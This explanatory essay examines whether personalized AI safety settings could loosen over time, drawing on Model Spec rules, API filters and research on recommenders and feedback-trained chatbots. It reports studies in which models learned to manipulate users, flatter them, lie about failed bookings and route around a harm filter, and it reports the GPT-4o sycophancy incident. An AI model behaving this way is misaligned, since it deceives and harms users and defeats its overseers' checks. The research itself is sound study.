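# Personalized AI safety settings and the risk of a permissiveness ratchet

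## What personalized safety settings are and what a ratchet would mean

Most AI systems that hold conversations, write stories or pick videos withhold some material, such as explicit sex, gore and instructions for hurting people. A fixed limit applies to everyone, and no user can change it. A personalized safety setting is a limit that differs between users, either because the user chose it or because the software inferred it from data about the user. Permissiveness is how much sensitive or harmful material a system will show or produce for a given user, and measuring it requires a fixed set of requests or items. If someone sends the same 100 requests from two accounts, and the system answers 30 from the first and 50 from the second, it is more permissive toward the second account.

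The worry is that the limit loosens to suit the user, the user's tastes shift in response, and neither easily goes back. "Permissiveness ratchet" is a descriptive label for this process and has no established source. The label is based on the "ratchet effect" in economics and sociology, a change that is easy to make and hard to undo. The standard example is public spending that rises during a crisis and stays high afterward.

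### The layers of a system

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules are at the top. Nobody can override them, and they mostly prohibit actions such as contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, or breaking the law. System rules are next. Only OpenAI can set or change them, and it can vary them with characteristics of the user such as age. Instructions from developers (the people who build apps on top of the model) rank third, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. The document's example of a guideline is the default against swearing. A user can implicitly override it by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate, and a user's history can have the same effect.

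In the October 2025 version, a system rule restricts erotica and extreme gore, with exceptions for scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts. Users can't unlock this content by asking, but OpenAI can, and it wrote in the same document that it was exploring ways to do so in age-appropriate contexts. A rule that users can't change may therefore still differ between users, so it is not a fixed limit in the sense used here. OpenAI can also make the rules stricter for some users, as it did when it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

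In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI commits to letting personalization override nothing above the guideline level. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that user-level defaults, such as truthfulness, should change only on explicit instruction and "shouldn't quietly drift". These are statements of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. It also acknowledges that the Model Spec covers only the model, while a user's experience also depends on other layers of the product, such as memory, custom instructions and monitoring.

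Google's Gemini API, through which developers send requests to Gemini models, has a more mechanical control. Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past the filters). Developers set a threshold for each, from blocking most suspect content to blocking none. The filters are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google reasons that the models' own training covers most uses. Other protections can't be switched off, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists the harms they guard against as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

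Note who holds this control. It is the developer, and the person using the finished app gets a personal setting only if the developer builds one. The thresholds are also easy to misread. They work on the probability that a text belongs to a category, and take no account of how bad it would be if it did. Google's illustration is a pair of sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The punch may get the higher probability score, although many readers would find the slashing worse. A developer who goes from "block most" to "block few" is letting through text that the classifier is less sure about, which isn't the same as letting through slightly stronger violence. (One version of the API, the one on Google's Agent Platform, does return separate severity ratings.)

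ChatGPT's control is a single switch. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, turning it on makes the model more cautious about content such as graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. Adults can normally turn it on or off. Teenagers have it on by default and cannot turn it off themselves, though a parent with a linked account may be able to. A school or employer can lock the setting for a whole workspace.

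ChatGPT relies partly on inference to decide who counts as a teenager. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software looks at signals such as the general topics a user brings up, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. Its estimate can override the date of birth the user entered. The estimate can also change later and move an adult from the ordinary version to the teen version until they prove their age. When the system identifies a teen account as belonging to someone 18 or older, the switch turns off automatically, and the user may turn it back on.

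AI Dungeon, an interactive fiction app, comes closest to a plain content dial. The player types an action and a language model continues the story. AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* describes three levels, Safe, Moderate and Mature, and compares them to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. Players start at Safe and must confirm that they are 18 or older to reach Mature. A classifier from an outside company, Hive, scores what the model writes. If the score fails the player's threshold, the app supplies a different continuation or tells the player that something went wrong. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* adds that the app generates several continuations for each move so that one can pass, which means a player may never notice the filter working. One filter, against sexual content involving minors, stays on even at Mature. The app also has a separate filter for browsing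 other people's stories, since some players want to write explicit material but not come across anyone else's.

### Three things that can move

Suppose a player of such an app sees much more violence in December than in June. The setting may have changed, the system may have begun to behave differently at the same setting, or the player's own preferences may have changed.

The setting is easier to check than the model's behavior, at least where the user picks it, because the provider can record every change. AI Dungeon's help page gives an example of how behavior can vary under one setting. At the Mature level, where the app does not limit mature content, some models still break off a story with an apology and decline to continue. The company attributes this to the data developers used to train those models, and advises players to try again, which usually works. Two players at the same level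 can therefore run into different limits, and so can one player on two attempts. The company may also adjust what its levels mean in response to feedback, so the content allowed under "Moderate" could change from one year to the next.

Stored information about the user is another way for behavior to change while the menu stays put. Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey of personalized language models, write a personalized response as

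$$y = \mathrm{LLM}(x, U, M)$$

where *x* is the current request, *U* is a compact description of the user (age, declared interests, inferred tastes) and *M* is a memory built from past conversations. Leave out *U* and *M* and the result is a stateless baseline, the same model answering the same request with no stored information about who is asking. Apart from the random variation between any two runs, a difference between the personalized answer and the baseline comes from what the system has stored. And since *M* grows out of earlier exchanges, a user's old requests can alter today's answers without anyone having opened the settings page. The direction of the change is a matter for experiment, though MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* already reports that such features often make models more agreeable over long conversations.

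A preference shift is a change over time in what a person chooses or says they want. People's preferences shift for many reasons, most of them unrelated to software. The induced shift is the part that the system caused, judged against what would have happened without it. That comparison is difficult because no usage log records that alternative.

A change in what a user asks for can look like a change in what the app allows. If a player starts asking for bloodier scenes and the app keeps granting the same kinds of request as before, the stories get bloodier but the app is no more permissive. Submitting a fixed set of requests through the account at intervals would show whether permissiveness had changed. Counting violent scenes would not, because the count can rise when only the player's requests have changed.

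### What would make loosening a ratchet

A permissiveness ratchet needs both feedback and asymmetry. Feedback means that what the system shows or produces changes what the user asks for or accepts, which in turn moves the limit. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes the general loop, in which a service observes behavior, infers something about the user, adapts what it presents, and then uses the user's new response to adapt again. Asymmetry means that limits loosen more easily than they tighten, so each loosening becomes the starting point for the next.

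A ratchet requires both feedback and asymmetry. Feedback alone can reduce exposure as well as increase it. A viewer who tires of gore skips it, and the feed then offers less. With asymmetry alone, people can get stuck at a looser setting, but nothing pushes them further. For example, if turning a filter off takes one tap and turning it back on means searching through three menus, many users will end up with a looser setting than they would choose on reflection. The asymmetry may also be in the person, if exposure strengthens tastes that don't weaken when the exposure stops.

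Suppose Ines is writing a detective story in an interactive fiction app with three content levels. The app keeps fading out before the murder, so she moves from the lowest level to the middle one. In spring she begins a war novel and moves to the top level. In summer she returns to detective stories and goes back to the middle level. Until June her settings only rose, which would have looked alarming on a chart. But this is not a ratchet, because each change followed the plot she had in mind, lowering the level took the same two taps as raising it, and her taste in stories stayed much the same.

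The app could instead set the level itself, based on which continuations Ines keeps and which she rewrites. During the war novel she keeps the bloody ones, and the app raises her level. After some weeks, scenes that used to grip her feel flat. She rewrites them to be harsher, and the app responds by raising the level again, which creates a feedback loop. The level also rises more easily than it falls. When she goes back to detective stories, the app starts at the highest level the war novel reached, and a dozen gentle scenes lower its estimate by less than one brutal scene had raised it. The feedback and this asymmetry together make a ratchet. It would be hard to detect from outside, because the record of levels and rewrites could look identical if Ines had picked up the harsher taste from a television series and the app were only following her.

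Users describe something like the upward half of this. *Beyond Her* (2026), an interview study of role-play companions (chatbots that play a character of the user's choosing), found that some participants sought increasingly novel or stimulating content and deliberately tested how far a character would go. One man who repeatedly started sexual conversations said he had to be "very careful" not to escalate, because "the system can give you anything". Other participants encountered risky material they had not sought, when a character turned out differently from what they expected. These interviews cannot establish whether the companion changed anybody's taste, and the man's remark is as much about holding back as about going further.

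Much of the older evidence on escalation comes from recommender systems, the software behind video feeds. A recommender can only select from existing items, whereas a generative model can produce whatever the user asks for, up to its limits. Li and colleagues think this could tighten the feedback loop, since a chatbot can reshape its answer around the user's latest reply. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and do not assume that repeated use of AI is harmful.

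### Where people disagree

There are three competing views on how seriously to take these concerns. One is that adaptive systems change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that training a system to maximize users' future satisfaction rewards it for making those users easier to satisfy. A second view is that people's existing demand drives what they consume. *Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022) explains the viewing of extreme political videos by supply and demand, and Horta Ribeiro (2019) quotes an earlier version of the paper as saying that "the audience already existed" and had only lacked videos to its taste. The third view is that personal settings make people safer because, as Luo and colleagues point out, the same answer about the dose of a medicine can suit one person and endanger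 another. The Family Online Safety Institute's *The AI Personalization Safety Debate* (2026) gives reasons for and against personalization. Uniform filters have struggled to protect young people because they block keywords and miss the distress behind a search, but a model that mirrors a vulnerable teenager's preferences can reinforce the harm. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether a system pushes users toward stronger material when their own behavior holds steady, whether exposure changes what people want and whether that change wears off, whether assistants become more permissive as they store more about someone, and whether the controls are easier to loosen than to tighten. People could agree on all of these and still dispute when a changed preference is a harm and when it is someone finding out what they like.

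## The view that adaptive systems change what people want

A system rewarded each time a user is satisfied can increase its reward by getting better at giving users what they want or by changing them so they are easier to satisfy. Ordinary training rewards both equally, so people who hold this view expect systems to do some of both.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument about content recommendation. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, summarize it roughly as follows. Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and does more of whatever earns reward over time. Such a recommender may come to choose items for how they will affect the user's later interests and beliefs, as well as for how well they suit the user now.

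Carroll, Russell and their colleagues give an example involving a personal limit. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than continually encouraging good habits. So it ignores the limit and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self, who set the limit, might be horrified.

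### A model in which preferences can move

The usual mathematical model of such a system is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a single reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes, so the model has no room for a person whose tastes shift. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

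$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the outside world, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, so the same person can score the same step high in one state and low in another. Because $\theta_{t+1}$ depends on $a_t$, the system's current action affects how the person will score it later.

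Somebody then has to decide which version of the person does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and the one closest to how recommenders use reinforcement learning is "real-time reward":

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

$H$ is the optimization horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward. A click at step $t$ reflects the user's preferences at step $t$, so a system that maximizes total clicks is combining choices made under preferences that may change along the way.

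In the paper's main example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his original preferences. The scores are as follows. (Carroll and colleagues spell out the full set in an appendix, for a mathematically identical example in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise.)

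| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Score under Bob's original preferences | −100 | 10 |
| Score under Bob's changed preferences | 100 | −100 |

If the system shows Bob conspiracy content at every step, the first exposure costs it 100 and each of the remaining $H-1$ exposures earns 100:

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Over a horizon of $H$ steps, influencing Bob earns $100(H-2)$ and leaving him alone earns $10H$, so influencing him earns more when the horizon is three steps or longer. The totals are 0 for influence and 20 for leaving him alone at two steps, 100 and 30 at three steps, and 800 and 100 at ten.

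A single step of doing nothing would restore Bob's old preferences, but the system never takes that step because the changed Bob would score it at −100. Changing Bob is worthwhile only if at least three steps remain, whereas keeping him changed is worthwhile even with one step left. A ratchet needs this kind of asymmetry, which here comes entirely from the scoring.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the changed Bob gave only 10 points for conspiracy content, the same as the original Bob gives for being left alone, the system would never recover its initial loss. In the example, the system earns more by influencing Bob because the changed Bob is easier to satisfy and so gives higher scores. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two sets of preferences and a permanent, predictable change from one to the other. If the system can earn a higher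 average reward per step after the change than it ever could without the change, then over a long enough horizon the best strategy is to change the person.

A skeptic could argue that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist because his total is higher. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes that satisfaction at different times adds up and that the scores of two different selves can be compared, both of which are disputed. Letting the original Bob object more strongly as the horizon grows wouldn't help either, because the changed Bob could raise his own scores in response, and this could continue indefinitely.

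The system can do all this without intending to manipulate Bob, or even representing the fact that he has preferences. Training makes actions more frequent if high total reward tends to follow them, so if early conspiracy videos tend to precede many later clicks, the system will show more of them early on. Carroll and colleagues also leave intention out of their definition of influence. A system influences someone if their preferences evolve differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. This is close to the definition of an induced shift, and it includes accidental influence. In their example, a system rewarded only for acting at random still influences people if its behavior happens to change their preferences.

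### How far ahead the system looks

An obvious remedy is to make the system short-sighted. With a horizon of one step, it compares −100 with 10 and does not influence Bob. In general, a shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and gives the system less time to make up the reward it loses through other kinds of influence.

Some influence increases reward immediately, so even a short-sighted system has an incentive to exert it. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him that way because doing so earns a reward of 100 rather than −100. Clickbait is a more familiar example. A misleading headline wins a click today but leaves the reader more cynical about the next recommendation, and only a system that looks ahead will take the lost trust into account. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.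 They add that a horizon long enough to remove the incentive for clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn how to make people addicted. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

Building a short-sighted system is also harder than it sounds. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change their own future inputs, as a news feed does when it changes its readers. They distinguish an incentive that is present, meaning that the behavior would improve performance, from one that is revealed, meaning that the algorithm would learn the behavior given enough capacity and training. A feed trained only to get the next click has a hidden incentive to change its readers, meaning one that is present but not revealed. They tested whether such incentives stay hidden.

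In one test, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Whatever it did last time, defecting now scores half a point more than cooperating. But cooperating now adds a full point to the next round. A program that cares only about the current round should always defect. (Confusingly, "cooperation" is the unwanted behavior here, since it means giving something up now in order to improve one's own future circumstances.)

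Simple learning algorithms defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many learners then cooperated, although each was still adjusting only to the current round. This seems to happen because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is receiving the benefit when the learners are compared, and the copying step favors it. Even without population-based training, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set the weight on future rewards to zero.

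A developer could therefore add automated tuning to a feed that optimizes only for immediate results, leave its stated goal unchanged, and end up with a feed that changes its users to get better results later. Product teams arguably run a similar selection process by hand whenever they test several versions of a model on users and keep the most popular.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article always increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users came back more often if the top article suited them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also moved users' interests faster and further. The extra movement appeared only above about 60% accuracy, so only the stronger recommenders responded to the incentive. One countermeasure, moving learners between separate copies of the environment so that none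 could benefit from its own earlier actions, worked in the prisoner's dilemma but failed in the news recommender. The researchers programmed the drift in interests into the simulation, so the experiment can't show whether articles change real readers. It does suggest that the training method affects how much a recommender exploits such changes.

Even when short-sightedness works as planned, it removes only the reward for changing people. Krueger and colleagues point out that the system may still change them incidentally.

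### Whether systems act on the incentive

The main objection is that a deployed recommender may never learn to change people's tastes, even if it has an incentive to. One video may shift one person's taste too little for the system to learn from it, or there may be easier ways to get clicks, such as predicting people's tastes more accurately. Whether real systems learn to do this has to be tested empirically, because theorems about optimal strategies don't show which strategies a system will find.

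Kasirzadeh and Evans accept this and build it into their definitions. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender manipulating a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is *learnable* when recommendations can affect the user's preferences in ways that increase the recommender's later reward. A recommender *exploits* it when, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. The conditions for learnability are common because they follow from how recommenders learn from clicks over time. Exploitation is a property of a particular trained system, and checking for it directly would require training the same system on people whose preferences recommendations can't change.

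Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a Q-learning program that recommended 30 political articles in a row to each of five simulated users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. The simulation assumed that articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, which raised their chance of clicking their own side's articles later, up to a maximum of 75%. This assumption is a crude version of an effect that some studies of social media have found.

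With left-wing users, the program mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. It then took advantage of the resulting polarization by recommending articles from the user's own side. It tampered with every user except the centrist. The strategy requires little understanding, since the program had access only to the record of clicks and had no explicit model of anyone's opinions. Surprisingly, it made users more partisan by showing them articles they disliked. Someone who checked only whether each recommendation was a stronger version of the last would miss this.

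This shows that an ordinary algorithm can find the strategy when it exists, but the researchers made it easy to find. They wrote a reliable polarization effect into every simulated user, and they chose the simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The "deep" versions suited to large commercial systems lack that guarantee. Real users are also noisier, and real catalogs are much larger. Carroll and colleagues themselves treat it as an open question whether today's recommenders discover harmful long-term influence.

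### Language models that learn from approval

Chatbots raise the same question when developers train them on users' ratings. The main experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), used models that are small and old by current standards. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model whose developers had already given it safety training. A second language model played the user and rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the Llama model on both groups. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 128,000 opening situations, covering therapy-style conversations, bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

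Within a few rounds, the model was doing things that its safety training had nearly eliminated. It encouraged users who wanted to gamble, steal or take drugs. When a booking failed because of a technical error, it told the user that the booking had succeeded. Harmful behavior also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

The therapy conversations are the most relevant to personalized safety because each began with a stored profile of the user, much like an assistant's long-term memory. In one version, the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and to behave appropriately with everyone else, so it became more permissive toward particular people without anyone changing a setting.

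Profiles that described gameable users as gullible might have made them too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues, with half the users gameable. When the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, the model learned to treat people who liked red as gameable and people who liked blue as not. When there were no profiles and the opening messages were identical, the model had to work out during the conversation whether the user was gameable. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and, by mistake, in 20% of conversations with the others, who had never rewarded the behavior.

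Standard safeguards did poorly. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behavior. It did improve scores on general tests of toxicity and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. The researchers also tried removing conversations that another model judged harmful. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?").

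However, the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears that systems change what people want. The gameable users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful encouragement from the start, and training adapted the model to them without making them easier to satisfy. For this reason, Williams and colleagues avoid the word "tampering", which they think better fits deeper and more lasting changes in the user. The conversations about risky choices provide stronger evidence. In these, the user is undecided about, say, trying online bingo, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Those who did gave better ratings, but the researchers had scripted their good experience and call this part of the set-up unrealistic.

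They also tried to test whether longer horizons matter by training on conversations of up to ten steps. Harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, which is plausible, but the experiment still does not support the claim that longer horizons increase harmful behavior. No real people took part at any stage of the study.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping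 sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI also found that stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it.

The decision to release the update resembles the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI followed the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

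Compared with a simulation, this is better evidence that user approval can change a deployed model in ways its developer did not intend. It is still one company's early assessment of several changes released together, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. The model also changed for everyone, with no separate limit for each user, and OpenAI did not report measuring whether the users themselves changed.

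OpenAI's diagnosis also points to a short horizon. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. If that is right, the update was closer to clickbait than to Bob's conspiracy videos. The model won immediate approval, and a system that counted users' later reactions might have avoided the mistake. In Bob's case, the system must accept disapproval now to make the user easier to satisfy later. Neither the GPT-4o update nor the experiment by Williams and colleagues shows a language model doing that.

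## The view that people's own demand leads

When someone's feed fills with extreme videos, the recommender may only be matching what that person already liked. People who hold this view can accept that recommenders have an incentive to change their users. They think the incentive explains little, because most people who watch extreme material already wanted it and would have found it some other way.

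Munger and Phillips begin with supply. One person with a laptop camera can make an hour of political video in an hour, whereas a television program needs a crew. Viewers can pay YouTube creators directly, through monthly donations or by attaching money to a message that the creator reads out during a live stream, so a small, devoted audience can support a career. Munger and Phillips also count recommendations as supply, because they help creators find viewers. The demand comes from people, many of them young men, who are out of work, isolated or distrustful of mainstream news and have hours a day to watch or listen. Television had offered them little that matched their views.

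Munger and Phillips also tracked 35 right-wing channels, which they sorted into conservatives, the "alt-lite" and the openly white-nationalist "alt-right". Views of videos from the two more extreme groups rose until 2016 and fell steeply from mid-2017, even though those channels uploaded more in 2017 and 2018. YouTube began demoting far-right material only in January 2019, so the demotion can't have caused the fall. Munger and Phillips favor the explanation that extreme channels had briefly been the closest thing on YouTube to what ordinary conservatives wanted, and that viewers left when closer matches appeared.

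If that is right, it is evidence against a ratchet, which should have kept those viewers. But the view counts are channel totals, so they can't show that the same people moved. Munger and Phillips call their explanation a hypothesis and accept that earlier, unannounced changes to the algorithm might have caused the decline.

Under both this account and the incentive account, people with extreme tastes will have extreme feeds. The accounts differ on how people come to watch extreme content. If demand leads, extreme viewing should be concentrated among people who already held extreme views, and they should arrive through searches, subscriptions and links from other websites. If recommenders are changing people, many viewers should have moderate histories and have first reached extreme content through a recommendation.

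### What browsing histories show

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) draws on the desktop browsing histories of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They came from a panel run by the ratings company Nielsen and included about 21 million YouTube video views. The researchers labeled 974 political channels from far left to far right, with a separate "anti-woke" category for channels that mainly oppose progressive movements.

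The audience for far-right channels was small and did not grow, though its viewing time increased. Its members were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites, as we would expect if they already had these preferences before coming to YouTube.

How people reached the videos is less clear-cut. The table breaks down the views in each category, as percentages, by the page viewers had open immediately before the video.

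| Previous page | Left | Center | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 40 | 32 | 36 |
| External website | 34 | 40 | 41 |
| YouTube homepage | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Search | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| Channel or user page | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Viewers reached far-right videos from external sites more often than from other YouTube videos, but the same is true of centrist videos. Search, the obvious route for someone who knows what they want, was less common for far-right videos than for either of the other categories. Only the traffic from channel pages suggests an unusually loyal audience. The homepage also shows personalized recommendations, so the row for "another YouTube video" doesn't include all the traffic from recommendations.

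A click on a recommendation also doesn't prove that the recommendation caused the visit. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a hat recommended beside them, but might have searched for a hat anyway.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also checked whether people drifted toward the far right during long sessions. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were slightly more common near the beginning, the opposite of what the "rabbit hole" story predicts. This is good evidence against drift within a single session. It is weaker evidence against the slower influence the incentive account describes, which could take months and, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, might begin with material the user dislikes.

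Most people kept the same news diet from one month to the next. Among those who mainly watched right-wing channels, about 4% had moved to the far-right group a month later. That could add up if it happens every month, although the same people may have been moving back and forth. People who watched four far-right videos in one session later watched about 31 seconds more far-right content per day than similar people who hadn't. The researchers warn against reading this as an effect of the binge, since people may binge because they are already interested.

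*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) includes two things these histories lack: a measure of people's beliefs and a record of the recommendations they ignored. The researchers recruited 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension between July and December 2020. It recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube displayed beside them. For 851 participants, the researchers also had answers to a 2018 survey that measured hostile sexism and racial resentment.

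About 6% of participants watched something from an extremist channel, and 15% from an "alternative" channel, meaning one that presents discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Only 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

Hostile sexism in 2018 strongly predicted who these viewers would be. The researchers' model predicts 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels for someone with the lowest hostile sexism score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. The higher figure depends heavily on the model's assumption that each extra point multiplies viewing time. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not once the model accounted for hostile sexism.

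The subscription data fit the demand view better than the search data in the earlier study did. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of extremist views, and people who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of alternative views. Viewers also favored these channels when choosing among YouTube's recommendations. Alternative and extremist channels made up 54% of the recommendations displayed beside extremist videos, but 74% of those that viewers followed.

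Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit hole" events, in which a person followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. These events happened to 3.0% of participants and made up about one in 10,000 video views.

Several audits using artificial accounts have nevertheless found that blindly following recommendations leads to more extreme videos. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show how both results could be true. Its recommender suggested items that similar users had chosen, from a catalog of 600 items on five political topics. When a simulated user started with a far-right item and then clicked at random, the far-right share of recommendations rose from roughly 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users clicked according to their own tastes, most turned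 down the niche items they were offered, and they chose extreme items no more often than if they had picked from the whole catalog unaided. But the simulation gives every user fixed preferences, so it can't show whether repeated exposure would make people more likely to accept such items.

### Evidence that demand is not the whole story

A newer panel study fits the demand view less well. For *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics...*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later. They measured extremism by asking whether people would support groups that break the law or use violence for causes the respondents believed in. They compared the YouTube histories of 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with those of 286 whose views had changed little.

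The first group watched videos with about 7% more angry language and 13% more grievance language. But the anger in their videos fell by roughly 30% between the first and last quarters of the year, while it rose by 11% for the stable group. Neither a simple ratchet theory nor a simple demand theory predicts that people will become more extreme while the videos they watch become less angry.

Chandio and Nithyanand also tested whether changes in the videos that channels posted helped to predict what people watched over the next few days, or the other way around. For the group that became more extreme, changes in posted videos predicted viewing on three of six measures, including anger, while viewing predicted posted videos only on anger. They conclude that supply mostly led demand.

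I would put limited weight on that conclusion.

Chandio and Nithyanand reported whichever time lag gave the strongest result, which makes chance findings more likely. News events could also produce the pattern. Most of the channels that the more extreme group favored were news channels, including CNN and Fox, which would cover an event like the invasion of Ukraine before their viewers reacted to it. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows which change came first but can't establish a cause.

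Evidence from Twitter partly supports both sides. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) compared the posts the algorithm selected for 806 American users in February 2023 with the chronological feed available to each user at the same moment. The chronological feed divided people more sharply by party, which suggests that their own choices accounted for much of the division. But the algorithm also gave right-leaning accounts more exposure among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, which a system that only followed each user's politics would not have done. Those accounts probably gained exposure because they posted more agitating content and received attention from Elon Musk, the platform's owner.

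In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger has since moved toward a two-way account in which audiences and creators radicalize each other through fast feedback. Demand still matters, but not all of it has to exist before the videos are made.

### What the panels cannot settle

People in a browsing panel may have used the platform for years before the study begins. Chen and colleagues measured resentment before they recorded anyone's viewing, but YouTube could have contributed to that resentment before 2018. It could also have recommended the channels people were already subscribed to by 2020, so subscriptions show that people want those channels but not how they came to want them.

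The earlier study partly addresses this, because its data cover three years before YouTube's 2019 changes and still show no drift within sessions. Participants' attitudes were also stable. The correlation between 2018 and 2020 scores was 0.79 for hostile sexism and 0.92 for racial resentment. However, a large change in the 1% or 2% of people who watch most of the extreme material would barely affect correlations across the whole sample.

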